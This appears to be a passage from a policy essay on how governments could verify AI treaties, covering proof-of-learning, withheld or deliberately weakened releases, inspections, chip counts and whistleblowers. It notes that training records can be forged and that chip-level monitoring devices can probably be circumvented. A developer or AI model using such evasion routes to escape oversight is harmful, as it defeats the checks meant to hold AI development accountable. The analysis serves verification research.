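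An unusual skill sometimes reveals that a model was copied from another. In 2024 a group that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, which could read ancient characters from bamboo strips held at Tsinghua University. Developers in Beijing had trained their own model on unpublished scans of the strips, and Llama3-V made the same mistakes as theirs. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

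None of these methods would reliably detect distillation. The student model is trained from its own random starting weights, so its final weights don't resemble the teacher's.

To check how a developer trained a model, inspectors would need more than the finished weights. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training, along with the data used between them. An inspector picks some stretches of training between saved copies at random and repeats the calculations. If 100 of 1,000 stretches are false, an inspector who repeats 40 has about a 1.5 per cent chance of missing every false one, and uses 4 per cent of the computation of the original run.

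But researchers soon found ways to forge records that would pass verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists detecting such forgeries as an open problem. Besides, few open releases include copies of the model saved during training, though Ai2 does publish them.

### What developers can hold back

A public release shows the minimum that a developer can do. If DeepSeek's V4 Pro had exceeded an agreed limit, its release would have proved a breach, but releasing a model below the limit does not prove compliance, because DeepSeek might have a stronger one that it has not released. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release. A company that had knowingly broken a treaty would have good reason not to publish the evidence, so releases are most likely to expose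 developers that misunderstood the rule or did not care about it.

Developers can also weaken a model before they release it. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a test of that model would probably understate what Moonshot knows how to build. In November, the model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models slightly, so the size of that gap partly depends on the method.

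A late release is just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai had postponed new models because it could not get enough advanced chips. An American official who saw only the delay might take it for restraint or suspect that Z.ai was hiding something.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is secretly training a forbidden model. An honest company has a 20 per cent chance of releasing nothing for six months, and a cheating one has a 60 per cent chance. Six months of silence would then triple the odds of cheating, from 1:9 to 1:3, and raise the official's estimate to 25 per cent. If a chip shortage raises an honest company's chance of silence to 50 per cent, the estimate rises only to about 12 per cent. If a treaty forbids both kinds of company to publish, and both obey that rule, both will be silent and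 the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

Georgy Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the silence of Western physicists in 1942 because he knew which of them would normally have been publishing. A ban on open release would remove that kind of clue.

Beijing can learn less from public releases than Washington can, because the strongest American models are closed. Chinese testers can download Muse Glimmer or gpt-oss, but they would learn little from them about what OpenAI or Anthropic has in private. If the two governments relied on public releases to check a promise, the country with more open developers would reveal more about itself.

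### Inspections, chip counts and whistleblowers

Verification specialists do not rely much on public releases. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, and say that any one of them, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. They treat satellite images and publicly available information as less robust supplements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for finding secret data centres and training runs, none of which involves studying released models.

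The table compares releases with the main methods in the two papers.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The size and abilities of one model | The developer chooses what to release |
| Satellite images, power use, customs and bank records | Large data centres and purchases of chips | A state can hide buildings or make its own chips |
| Inspections of data centres | How many chips there are, and with activity logs what they did | The host country has to let inspectors in |
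| Security features in chips, or devices attached to them | Whether a declared training run is the one that took place | Much of the technology is unbuilt or untested |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach, including unreleased models | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Intelligence agencies | Any kind of breach | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

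Whistleblower programmes are closest to being ready because they need no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three insiders received $83 million between them for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. But an engineer in Hangzhou who reported a secret training run to foreign inspectors could expect prison, and Baker and colleagues accept that a treaty would have to protect whistleblowers from their own state. Small developers also have fewer people who could come forward. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small as a way to prevent leaks.

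Counting chips gives better evidence of compliance with a training ceiling than anything in a released file, because it also covers models that the developer keeps private. However, Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to circumvent devices in or around the chips until researchers make substantial progress.

Released weights have an advantage over all these methods because they cover small developers. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model on 16 chips is far below the scale that Baker and colleagues want to monitor, and satellites could not detect it. If it publishes the resulting weights, anyone can test them the same day. A public release may be the only evidence another country gets about the open-weight developers that a government finds hardest to answer for.

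### Evidence that spreads the danger

CAISI can download a model's published weights to measure its abilities, but hackers can download and use them too. If Washington persuaded Beijing to stop publication of the strongest weights, dangerous models would be harder to get, but Washington would lose its best evidence of how far Chinese developers had come. Some of that evidence may disappear even without a treaty. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets that call for tighter export controls.

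The Kimi K3 test suggests that foreign testers could still learn something from a closed model if its developer sold them access. They could not count its parameters, fine-tune it to look for hidden skills or be sure that other customers got the same model. The developer could also close their accounts.

The two governments could instead let each other's inspectors examine unpublished weights under guard. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could eventually run agreed tests without being able to copy the model, but much of the equipment has not yet been built or tested. Until then, Moonshot would have to trust American inspectors not to steal its best model, and the Americans would have to trust that Moonshot was showing them the right one.
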